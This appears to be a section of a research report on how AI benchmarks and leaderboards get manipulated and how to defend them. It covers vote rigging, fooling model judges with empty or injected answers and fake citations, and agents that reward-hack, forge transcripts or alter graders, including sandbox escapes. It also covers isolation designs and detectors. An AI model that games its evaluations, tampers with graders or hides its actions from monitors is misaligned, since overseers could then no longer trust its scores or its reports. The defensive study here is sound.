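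Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. Working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated users. These raise the cost of each account or vote. An open vote probably can't do more than that, because a rich attacker can always pay people to vote. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. This lets outsiders check the scores, but it can also help attackers. In Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, attackers with the full voting history gained five places on average, compared with three for those who knew only the public scores.

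Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is more reassuring about crude attacks than about ones designed to look like ordinary voting. The size of the leaderboard matters more, because the number of votes needed to rig it grows roughly in proportion. In the November 2026 tests by Fleisig and colleagues, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes on a board with 100,000. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so a similar gain there might take about 100,000. Arena's specialised boards for code and search are much smaller and therefore easier to rig.

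An attacker can raise a model's rank with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated voters who always picked the better reply but chose prompts that suited the target. Adding conversations in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Checks on individual votes would not detect this, because each vote is correct. Weighting languages or topics evenly would help, but the attacker can choose a category the operator has not thought of. Combining this tactic with extra models raised one target by 45 places, though only 9 of the 55 models rose more than ten.

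### Swaying a model judge

A model judge avoids the problem of fake voters, but its verdict depends on text the competitor wrote. BenchJack's V4 class covers text that gives the judge new instructions. Judges can also accept text that contains neither instructions nor an answer.

In an early demonstration from 2024, Raina and colleagues found that adding a short phrase to an answer could raise a model judge's score whatever the answer said. Later that year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* tested a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every question. It achieved top-ranked results on three popular benchmarks: a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Anyone reading the replies would have noticed the problem immediately, but developers use model judges so that people don't have to read them.

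Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure by accident while training a model with rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to phrases such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tried ten nearly empty answers, such as a lone colon or a blank space, on a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted these answers on one set of questions covering many subjects.

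| Judge | Average over ten empty answers | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen judge was much easier to fool than the smaller one, so a bigger judge is not always safer. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Training a judge on 20,000 examples of worthless openings reduced the error to almost zero, including for phrases it had not seen. No attacker planned the original failure. A developer who trains a model against a judge can end up with a model that exploits the judge, and that model would then score high on any benchmark with a similar judge.

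Tests in 2026 found that the strongest judges resist direct instructions in the text they evaluate fairly well. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) had models review scientific papers that contained injected text. The text raised the scores of 9.5% of low-scoring papers when GPT-5.4 was the reviewer and about 76% when Gemini 3 Flash was. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), injected text often made judges more accurate. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when an answer included a fake note from the evaluator, apparently because it treated the note as a reason to distrust the answer.

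In the same tests, fake citations, a subtler attack, still changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that wrote out its judgment, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. A fake citation looks like evidence, and a judge that can't look it up has no easy way to reject it. Testing a judge only against commands to award full marks would miss this weakness.

A judge's robustness also depends on its setup. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of 15 attacks on 12 models in which the wording of the judge's prompt alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The same researchers attacked a commercial judging service from Alibaba. Its defences stopped the usual attacks, but a combination of misleading content and long irrelevant text raised average scores from about 1.5 to over 6. A result for one judge with one prompt is therefore weak evidence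 of how robust the same model would be in another benchmark.

Leaderboards also use judges to look for cheating. Terminal-Bench now has an agent review every passing run in a submission for reward hacking, and plans to publish this judge so that submitters can check their runs before submitting. Publishing it is fair to honest submitters, but a dishonest one could use it to learn which runs avoid detection.

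### Tampering with what a benchmark depends on

A third party could also attack a benchmark's datasets, container images or software packages, and the effect could be hard to spot. If somebody changed ten answers in a 500-question benchmark, a model whose developer knew about the changes would lose nothing, while other models would lose up to two percentage points.

The closest documented case is from July 2026, when agents put a fake CyberGym image in OpenAI's package store. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CyberGym is the project behind ExploitGym, the test those agents were taking. The case shows that the route exists, but not that competitors or criminals have used it. The threat from them is inferred from ordinary software supply chains, where one compromised package can affect every program that installs it.

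Public votes offer another way to distort evaluations. Fleisig and colleagues warn that if developers reuse Arena prompts as a fixed test, prompts chosen to favour one model will also favour similar models in that test. This would not require a security breach, and the bias would remain in the test after Arena had corrected its own ranking.

### Permitted choices that still mislead

Rigging votes and hiding solutions inside an agent are plainly dishonest. Other choices break a rule by mistake, or break no rule but still make scores hard to compare.

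In 2025, OpenBlock gave its Terminal-Bench agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of 5. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that this raised the limit on 75 tasks and lowered it on three. The Terminal-Bench team believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and took first place again, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking, but nobody could have known this from the original score.

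The program around a model can matter just as much. On a research blog, Reiter (2025) recounts how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI, which had used a different setup, had reported. Reiter calls this gaming, but concedes that OpenAI could perhaps justify its choice. "Gaming" seems too strong if a company discloses its setup, since a developer may reasonably want to show what its model can do with good tools. But the resulting score isn't comparable with another model's score under a standard setup. Similarly, Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a company choose the standing instructions for its model. The current version no longer mentions this option.

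Publishing the best of several runs misleads in the same way as publishing the best of several private variants. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has an even chance of passing each one. Its score has a standard error of 5 points, so a developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result will report about 56% on average instead of 50%. The effect is usually smaller, because a model is nearly certain to pass some tasks and fail others. Repeating a test is good practice if the developer publishes the average, and even the best score is informative if the developer says how many runs it took.

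## Which practices from software security prevent manipulation, and what do they leave open?

Publishing every run would expose a lucky score, but it would not stop an agent from forging a result. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish *inner protections*, which rely on the model to behave well, from *outer protections*, which limit what it can do even if it doesn't. They find that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. The written rules in Dreadnode's study were an inner protection, and some models cheated even when the wording was strictest. Outer protections come mostly from ordinary software security.

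### What each practice prevents

| Practice | Failure it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent changes the tests or reads the answers on a machine it shares with the grader | Whatever the agent may submit; flaws in the container or virtual machine |
| Least privilege | The agent uses rights or logins that the task never required | Misuse of access that the task does require |
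| Privilege separation | The agent's code produces a result and also certifies it as correct | Correct results that the agent obtained in an unintended way |
| Fresh environments | Files or processes left by one run or test change the next | Notes that agents pass through a service outside the environment |
| Strict input checking | Oversized or malformed output breaks the grader or takes control of it | Well-formed output that is false |
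| Failing closed | A crash, timeout or missing result counts as a pass | Tests that accept bad work without crashing |
| Network allowlist | The agent downloads the solution or contacts outsiders | Anything on the sites it may visit |

Houlamy and colleagues argue that a stronger sandbox would not stop the documented attacks on graders, because those attacks used access that the benchmark itself had given the agent. In the Terminal-Bench task where a program's Python part can replace its C part, moving both from a container to a virtual machine would still leave them together. To prevent such attacks, the designer has to change which components share an environment. The sandbox still matters for preventing escapes like the ones at OpenAI in July 2026, because an escape would defeat every boundary that a grader sets up inside the sandbox.

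Least privilege applies to passwords and keys as well as files. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks, lets an evaluator give a credential to only the agent or only the grader, and its guidance is to keep the sandbox provider's login out of the sandbox. In SplitBench, a relay outside the agent's environment adds the key for the agent's model to each request, so the agent doesn't hold the key.

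Using a new environment for each run stops one agent from leaving files for the next. Using a new environment for each test within a run also stops the Python part from replacing the C part. Neither would have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging notes, because their message board was in a package store outside the sandboxes.

### Which isolation measures matter most

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much exposure each of six common measures would remove if a benchmark used it alone. For each measure, they asked which of their 419 exploit episodes, from 178 task packages, it would have made impossible. A package counted as protected on one of their integrity dimensions only if the measure would have stopped every episode involving that dimension.

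| Measure | Estimated effect on the exposed packages |
|---|---|
| Grading in a separate environment | Removed 82–95% on each of four dimensions (I1 to I4) |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading starts | Removed most of what separation removed on hidden information (I1) |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | Removed about half on hidden information (I1) and on control of the grader's files and tools (I2) |
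| Making task files read-only | Removed about a third on control of the grader's files and tools (I2) |
| Restricting system calls and special privileges | Removed 2% |
| Blocking the network | Removed 2% |

The other two dimensions in the first row are the handoff of the agent's work (I3) and the source of the score (I4). Separate grading was the only measure that removed any exposure on either. The routes that remained often used something the task required, such as a mailbox the agent had to query or the one file it had to submit.

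Hiding the grader's files is the easiest useful measure. Most leaks of hidden information came from files that the benchmark had left in the agent's environment, so a benchmark author who cannot yet move the grader can still get much of the benefit by adding those files after the agent finishes.

None of the six measures affected failures that count as passes (I5) or weak task definitions (I7). All six restrict access, while these two problems lie in how the grader interprets what it receives. Developers can usually fix I5 by changing how the grader handles errors, but I7 needs better tests.

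These percentages are judgements about past runs. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents under each measure, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. The real reductions could therefore be smaller, especially for measures that close only some routes.

### When blocking the network helps

The 2% figure for blocking the network contrasts with Dreadnode's hacking exercises, where 96% of the cheating cases without a rule involved the web. The tasks explain much of the difference. Agents in BenchShield's collection mostly exploited something on the local machine, such as a writable file that determined the score, whereas Dreadnode's agents had search tools and Cybench exercises have public walkthroughs.

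Another difference between the two studies is that Dreadnode counted runs, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted task packages. If a package had nine episodes that relied on the web and one local episode on the same dimension, a network block would stop nine of the ten, but the package would still count as exposed.

Evaluators should therefore set network access task by task and restrict it wherever solutions are public. *reward-hack-bench*, a small demonstration by the sandbox provider Islo Labs, has eight tasks, four from SWE-bench and four from Cybench, and each prompt includes a way to retrieve the solution. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in every trial with open network access and in none under the right network policy, which did not reduce honest solutions. This shows that a policy can block a known shortcut, but because the prompts supplied the shortcut, it doesn't show how often an agent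 would look for one.

An *allowlist* limits which sites an agent may reach but does not control what the agent does there. SplitBench's network proxy can refuse a connection to an unlisted site, but it cannot distinguish a software package from a published solution when the agent fetches either from a permitted site. A finer filter would have to inspect encrypted traffic, which would give the proxy access to everything the agent sends.

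Tools that run on the model provider's servers are another gap. If a model uses its provider's web search, the request never passes through the sandbox's network, so even strict sandbox rules do not apply to it. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat such a tool as network access, and to leave it off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about the tool. SplitBench turns these tools off by default.

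### How SplitBench grades "ace"

SplitBench separates running the agent's work from judging it. On the ABS task, where `"abcdef"[::2]` must return "ace", grading works as follows:

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench stops that environment, along with anything the agent left running.
2. SplitBench compares the interpreter's source folder with the original and copies out the files that changed. It leaves behind test files, compiled files and everything outside the folder.
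3. It applies the changes to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
4. A trusted program called the *Oracle* releases a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the results it expects.
5. A small program called the *adapter* runs each expression through the interpreter and returns what comes out, such as the string "ace".
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and is not too large.
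7. The Oracle, which runs outside the test environment, compares every value with its own list. The agent passes only if all of them match.

In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench moves the expected value and the comparison out of that environment.

Even if code in the modified interpreter took over the test environment and replaced the adapter, a false report that every test passed would not be enough, because the Oracle checks the value returned for each of the task's 109 inputs. For example, the correct value is "ace" for one input, "fedcba" for the same string with a step of minus one, and an error message for a step of zero. The agent's code first receives the inputs during grading, when it has no network access and no copy of the answers. It therefore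 has to compute the right values, which on a well-tested task practically means doing the task.

The argument fails if the agent already has the answers. DeepSWE's tests are public, so a model could build a table of their results into the interpreter. SplitBench makes such a table useless only where the original tests use random inputs, which the Oracle generates from the operator's secret number. Other tasks would need unpublished inputs to get the same protection.

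The remaining practices address attacks on the Oracle itself. SplitBench divides the 109 inputs into four groups, each starting from its own copy of the built interpreter, so one group cannot affect another. The Oracle has time and memory limits. If the agent's code crashes, hangs or returns something malformed, the attempt fails. If the container software breaks, the attempt gets no verdict, because that failure is not evidence about the agent's work.

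### What the SplitBench trials found

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. They used one instance of Claude Opus 5.5 to write each conversion and others to review it. They converted 112 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 68 of Terminal-Bench's 89.

They then checked whether the new graders gave the same verdicts as the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempted the tasks, and the old and new graders marked the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passed. These errors occurred without an attack, so failing closed, which means counting a crash as a failure, would have corrected ordinary scores too. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original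 grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of a mistake in two conversions. Counting them as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%, which is still high.

Before accepting a conversion, Houlamy and colleagues also tested it with attacks written for that task. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is less informative, because a conversion had to reject its attacks before it could enter the study, whereas the original graders are ones that people use, and over half of the attacks worked on them.

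The adversarial trial was a more independent test. Opus 5.5 attacked each converted task twice, once with only a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had access to the hidden answers. The model's safety filters stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and 64 of the remaining 307 passed without solving the task.

| Cause of the unearned pass | General description only | Grading code visible |
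|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Total passes | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

Securing the grader does not fix weak tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every whole number below ten million. In another task, the agent has to write a filter that removes scripts from web pages. The attacker's filter rejected every page that contained a script instead of removing the script, and the tests accepted it.

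Weak tests accepted work that didn't solve the task in 34 cases. Of these, 29 came from Terminal-Bench, which is 43% of its converted tasks, compared with 4% for DeepSWE. For Terminal-Bench, better tests now seem at least as urgent as better isolation.

The three faked implementations returned correct values by other means. One DeepSWE task, for example, asks for new statistical functions in a software library, and the attacker's code called another library that already had them. The Oracle checks only the returned values, not how the agent's code produced them.

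The two conversion mistakes show that automated conversion can introduce flaws that reviewing agents approve. In Terminal-Bench's chessboard task, a comment in the Oracle's code contained the expected answer, and the attacker read it. In the other case, the new grader never tested the server that the agent had to set up. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review each conversion if nobody plans to attack it first.

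The attacker found no flaws in SplitBench itself, which is encouraging, but the test had limits. The attacker was told not to escape its container or attack the relay, the proxy or the host machine, so the trial covered the grading design and not the isolation underneath it. The same model also wrote, reviewed and attacked the conversions, so it may have missed the same flaws each time. Even if the 307 attempts were independent, finding no flaws would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%.

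SplitBench also makes one large exception to its rule. Many DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that old features still work. Converting each test would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the test runner's report for them. An agent still has to get the new feature's values right to pass, but it could break an old feature and forge the report to hide the damage.

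### What evaluation frameworks do now

Most evaluators use an existing framework, and the main ones have improved in 2026. They differ in how close the agent's code gets to the answers during grading.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the expected answers are | Who applies the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the agent's sandbox | Depends on the task; the scorer runs on the host | The task's author |
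| Harbor with a separate grader | A second sandbox | Usually the same second sandbox | The framework, by default |
| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The grader's container, as an unprivileged user | The same container, behind file permissions | The task's author |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each case | Outside that environment | The framework |

METR runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk, where each sandbox starts with no internet access. At its *strict* level, Hawk also removes containers' special privileges, limits network access to what the evaluator lists, and puts a barrier between the sandbox and the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. An exploit written for the host's kernel, like the one OpenAI's agents used, would then reach a substitute instead of the kernel itself. If Hawk cannot apply one of these controls, it fails closed by not starting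 the evaluation.

The strict level is not the default, though an operator can make it so. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and each task sets its own network access. Both levels limit what an agent can reach, but neither changes how Inspect grades the agent's work. An agent at the strict level could still alter the sandbox where the tests will run.

In May, Harbor (2026) introduced separate grading as an option, in which the grader receives only the files that the task's author lists. Harbor's current documentation labels separate grading as the default. Harbor explains that it also stops the agent's container before collecting evidence from companion services, so that leftover processes cannot interfere. Task authors can set different network rules for the agent and the grader, although Harbor's *Network Policy* notes that support depends on the sandbox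 provider.

A second sandbox protects the tests only until the agent's code enters it, as happens in DeepSWE. The Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor added in the autumn, addresses this problem by letting a check run the agent's code under a separate user account with few rights. Rewardkit is a package for writing checks and model judges. Terminal-Bench began adopting the Worker in November.

Houlamy and colleagues point out that the Worker keeps the expected answers in the same container as the agent's code, so a mistake in the file permissions or a flaw in the kernel could expose them. They add that all of a task's tests share that container, and that a task author can undo the protection by accepting the submitted program's exit code as proof of success. Houlamy and colleagues are comparing a rival design with their own, but a reader can check the architectural differences. For an existing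 benchmark, the Worker is probably the easier improvement, and SplitBench the stronger one.

### Repairing the checks themselves

Much of the gain came in the first two rounds, which lowered the rate to 76.8%. The next 13 lowered it by another 14 percentage points. More rounds would probably help a little, but the trend doesn't suggest that the rate would soon approach zero.

How well the repairs worked depended on how the loop was set up. When the attacking model could not read the grader's code during the repairs, the final attack success rate was 91.2%, so the repairs hardly helped against an informed attacker. When the repairing model could change the checks but not the list of files carried over into grading, the rate was 86.6%. Collecting up to 15 attacks before making a single repair left the rate at 72.5% or more.

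One software-repair task shows why repeated rounds of attack and repair work better than a single repair. The first repair added the grader's own tests, but they relied on a comparison function that the submitted code could replace, and the next attack replaced it. The repairing model then wrote a separate function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the third repair put the comparisons directly into the tests. Three later attacks all succeeded against the single-repair version, which still used the replaceable function, but failed against the version produced by repeated rounds.

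A list of permitted files can also be too short. In a task about an image classifier, one repair accepted all 11 known honest solutions, but a fresh attempt produced an honest solution that needed a file missing from the list. The model then corrected the list. An evaluator who tightens the handoff should therefore test it with new solutions, because the known ones may not use every file that an honest solution could need.

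Speed tests such as KernelBench are harder to protect because the grader has to run the submission to time it. Zeng and colleagues measured the time from outside the submitted program, which cut the success rate of unaided attacks by Opus 5 from 93.1% to 3.1%. But when the grader's code was visible, 92.5% of attacks still succeeded, and 81.1% did after the repairs.

In one KernelBench task, the submission gave correct answers during the correctness check but worthless ones during timing. Once the grader also checked the timed answers, the next attack computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The grader needed new inputs for each run. Putting the submission and the grader on separate machines would not have solved this, because the mistake was in what the grader measured.

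Most of SplitBench's tasks came from DeepSWE, where the tests are stronger, so the 25% of informed attacks that succeeded against it can't be compared directly with the 63.1%. On Terminal-Bench alone, SplitBench accepted unsolved work on at least 43% of tasks over two attempts, while Zeng and colleagues' final graders did so on 71.6% over three. Different attackers and rules could also explain part of that gap. The methods address different weaknesses, so a benchmark could use SplitBench to protect the verdict and a repair loop to strengthen the tests it inherits.

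Neither study reports how much effort a determined attacker would need. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating an environment as effectively secure if an attacking agent cannot compromise it within a set budget, such as $10,000. That budget would be useful to publish beside a success rate, though it would need updating as models improve and become cheaper.

### Costs and tasks that do not fit

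The computing costs are modest. Converting a task to SplitBench cost a median of about $10 at public prices, and converting all 180 cost about $3,000, excluding coordination and later corrections. Zeng and colleagues' loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the model calls that checked the results. Agents took about as long under SplitBench as under the original harness. For Sonnet 5.5, the median times were 157 and 152 seconds, respectively.

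Careful review may cost more than the computing. The new grading code for the ABS task was over 500 lines long, and any line could contain a mistake. The reviewing agents found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, including security problems in 67 tasks.

Stronger isolation can also slow an agent down. In one of METR's most restricted configurations, a sandbox with half a processor could start about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 when the network was open. Much of the difference disappeared when many programs ran at once. A benchmark with a time limit could penalise an agent for the slowdown, so evaluators should set the limit under the same isolation they will use in the test.

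Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues could not convert, eight failed for practical reasons such as size. The other 14 did not fit the design, and all came from Terminal-Bench:

- Five needed special privileges or changes to system files.
- Four set a speed target.
- Three required the agent to leave a program running, such as a server.
- Two had results outside any folder that SplitBench could sensibly copy.

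Harbor's separate grader has a similar limit, because it receives copied files and not running programs. An author can sometimes rewrite a task to require the files that start a server instead of a running server, so that the grader can start the server itself. The agent then no longer has to keep the server working, but for most purposes that is a small loss.

METR reports that none of Hawk's hardened sandboxes can give an agent access to a graphics processor, so tasks that need one have to run in ordinary containers. The grader must then run untrusted code to measure its speed, with weaker isolation than other tasks get. METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or using separate machines.

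Tests of desktop and browser use, such as OSWorld, may be the hardest to convert. The result of many of their tasks is the state of a running system, which the agent changes throughout the test. Copying a few files would not capture that state, and copying the whole machine would also copy anything the agent had tampered with. Until a better method exists, evaluators of such tasks will depend more on records of the agent's actions, stored where the agent cannot change them.

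## Can manipulation be detected after a run?

Reviewers can often tell that an agent manipulated its evaluation, but this depends heavily on which records they have. They can examine the agent's transcript, the files it left behind, and the surrounding infrastructure's records.

| Evidence | What it contains | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's messages and commands, the output it received and sometimes its reasoning | Everything it writes, and the log itself if the log is within its reach |
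| Files | The submitted work and anything else in the sandbox | Nearly everything |
| Infrastructure records | Files opened, network connections, what entered grading and where the score came from | Its own actions, but not the record of them if the recorder runs outside the sandbox |

An accurate transcript can still omit important actions. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), when an agent runs a script, the transcript shows one command but not the files the script reads, the servers it contacts or the other programs it starts. An operating-system monitor can record all of these.

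A transcript can also be false, as Wijk and colleagues found in the OpenAI incident. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) demonstrated the general problem with a scripted agent that rewrote its own copy of a transcript. One rewrite hid two actions from a simple keyword-based reviewer, but a signed record outside the sandbox still contained them. A real agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, never touched its transcript in 40 runs, so tampering may be rare on ordinary coding tasks.

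Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody can classify reward hacking without the agent's full instructions, which may be scattered across the benchmark, the agent program and the model provider. They also want the log to include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision.

### BenchShield's labelled runs

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, so that there would be enough evidence to judge each one. Three people reviewed each selected run, and 314 of the 456 (69%) contained reward hacking.

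That figure describes the selected runs, not agents in general. SkillsBench and ClawsBench, a benchmark of office work in simulated services, supplied 31,482 of the public runs but only 73 of the labelled ones. The other 383 labelled runs came from public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, and researchers had elicited some of the exploits.

The median first attempt at manipulation came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. A reviewer who reads only the opening steps would therefore miss most attempts, and one who reads only the final answer may see nothing wrong. The benchmarks' own records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score.

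### Finding the routes before a run

BenchShield starts with a static check of a task's files and configuration before any agent runs. The check traces how the agent's control, protected information, failures and leftover files could spread through the pipeline. For example, BenchShield reports any path through which the agent could control the source of the score.

Zheng and colleagues compared this check with BenchJack on the exploits in their collection, using the same model for both. They switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds working exploits, so the comparison covers only what each tool finds by reading.

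| Benchmark | Complete exploit chains found: BenchShield | BenchJack | Exact channels named: BenchShield | BenchJack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 88% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| ClawsBench | 100% | 94% | 78% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 77% | 23% | 43% | 16% |

These figures combine five attempts by each tool. In a single attempt on Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield found 66% of the chains on average and BenchJack found 19%. ClawsBench provides little evidence about the difference between the tools, because its 12 tasks are variants of one environment.

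BenchShield's lead is large, but the comparison relies on Zheng and colleagues' own translation of BenchJack's findings. It also measures only how many real routes each tool found. A tool that reported every conceivable route would score well but leave maintainers to work out which warnings mattered.

### Four verdicts on a run

A static check cannot tell which agents used a route. BenchShield therefore also records what happens during the run and gives one of four verdicts, separately from the task's score:

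- *Checked* means that the task and the run passed all the checks that applied.
- *VectorExposed* means that the task offers a route to manipulation, but there is no evidence that this agent took it.
- *AgentViolation* means that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to. The agent that wrote to a protected folder in the Civilization VI task gets this verdict even though it scored zero.
- *Inconclusive* means that the evidence is missing, contradictory or of a kind that BenchShield does not support.

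Fixed rules produce the structural part of the verdict in under two minutes, without a language model. AI auditors then examine the questions that the rules cannot settle. Each auditor sees only the evidence for its own question, and it can add findings but cannot delete or change recorded events. With the auditors, a verdict costs about $5–10.

The auditors are necessary because some manipulation looks normal in the infrastructure records. In one task, the agent had to write a program that marks mathematical answers and use it to score a small language model. The agent's program stored the expected verdicts for the visible test cases and took the others from the software that was testing it. The agent then fabricated the model's results from the answer key, without running the model. All the recorded actions were ordinary writes to the agent's own workspace, including the files the task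 had asked for.

In another task, the agent had to plan the movements of a walking robot. Its program altered the grader's robot model so that almost any movement would count as physically valid. The change happened during grading, after the agent had stopped, so even in a perfect record the grader would have appeared to make it. An auditor that read the submitted program and its editing history attributed the change to the agent.

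Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 60 tasks where the static check could not determine whether the agent was responsible. They used reference solutions, honest runs by a live agent and replays of known exploits.

| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on a safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on an exposed task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
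| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 121 of the 126 cases where it reached a verdict, or 96%. Counting the 18 inconclusive cases as errors would lower this to 84%. It never gave an exploit the verdict *Checked*, which would have been the most dangerous mistake.

A language model given only the task, the transcript and the original result detected manipulation with 36% accuracy. It missed 65% of the manipulated runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough information for reliable detection.

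That conclusion seems too strong. The test used a separate sample of runs, so the 36% and the 96% aren't directly comparable. The model also had to answer yes or no, so its accuracy would have been near 50% if the transcripts held no useful information. Reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy to about 64%. Perhaps the model and the annotators disagreed about what counts as reward hacking, for instance whether failed attempts count.

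### What AI reviewers catch

Other studies found that language models can detect manipulation much more accurately when given transcripts. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which pooled several collections, two off-the-shelf models exceeded 93% accuracy. The strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections with long records of tool use than on the other open-ended collections. Agent evaluations produce long records, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

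One of those two collections is MALT, which METR (2025) built from manually reviewed runs because it lacked reliable labels for checking its own monitors. The other is TRACE, introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic coding sessions for TRACE, and software engineers checked them. Of the 517 sessions, 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of reward hacking.

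The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. Macro F1 averages a detector's performance on the honest and the manipulated sessions, so these figures are not the share of exploits caught. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 33% on a set with this mix of sessions.

Reviewing sessions in groups probably helps because an unusual session stands out beside normal ones. Detection also improved when more of the sessions in the group were honest. An evaluator usually has many runs of the same task and can easily compare them. The comparison might work badly if most runs used the same exploit, since the exploit would then look normal.

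Models found changes to tests fairly easily but struggled with exploits that depended on context. They often excused an exploit if the user in the session had accepted the work or if the agent had been open about what it did. But the sessions were synthetic and the instructions called for subtle exploits, so the scores may understate how well these models detect cruder ones.

Honest failure can also be mistaken for manipulation. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied a task in which an agent had to match orders with delivery records. The agent was shown a score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the list, but an honest agent that got some quantities wrong could end up with the same inflated score.

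Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 runs with attempted exploits and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm, but the test was easy because the rules described the same two exploits that defined the labels.

Kezendirane then tried an exploit that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned, in which the agent added orders to its list and completed them to raise the average. Gemini usually described what the agent did correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs. A smaller Llama model flagged all 25 runs in a follow-up test, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A person checking those explanations might well have dismissed the correct flags.

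In Ghosh's results, the language model did better than fixed rules at detecting manipulation. Claude models attempted unsolvable coding tasks from ImpossibleBench and cheated by writing special cases for the faulty tests.

| Reviewer | Cheating runs caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Fixed rules applied to the infrastructure record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

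Adding a special case to the code is an ordinary edit to a file the agent is supposed to edit, so the record of the action reveals little and someone has to read the code. Ghosh concludes that the record can serve as evidence for a judge but can't replace one. BenchShield's design is consistent with this, since it needs both fixed rules for forbidden access and auditors to interpret the submitted work.

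### How CAISI reviews its logs

CAISI began developing its review tool with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as any internet search or any solution that differed from the intended one. People checked the flags, and the team used their decisions to refine the reviewers' instructions. NIST reports that using several independent reviewer models helped because their disagreements exposed unclear rules. Clearer rules in the agents' prompts also reduced false alarms because they gave the reviewers a definite standard to apply.

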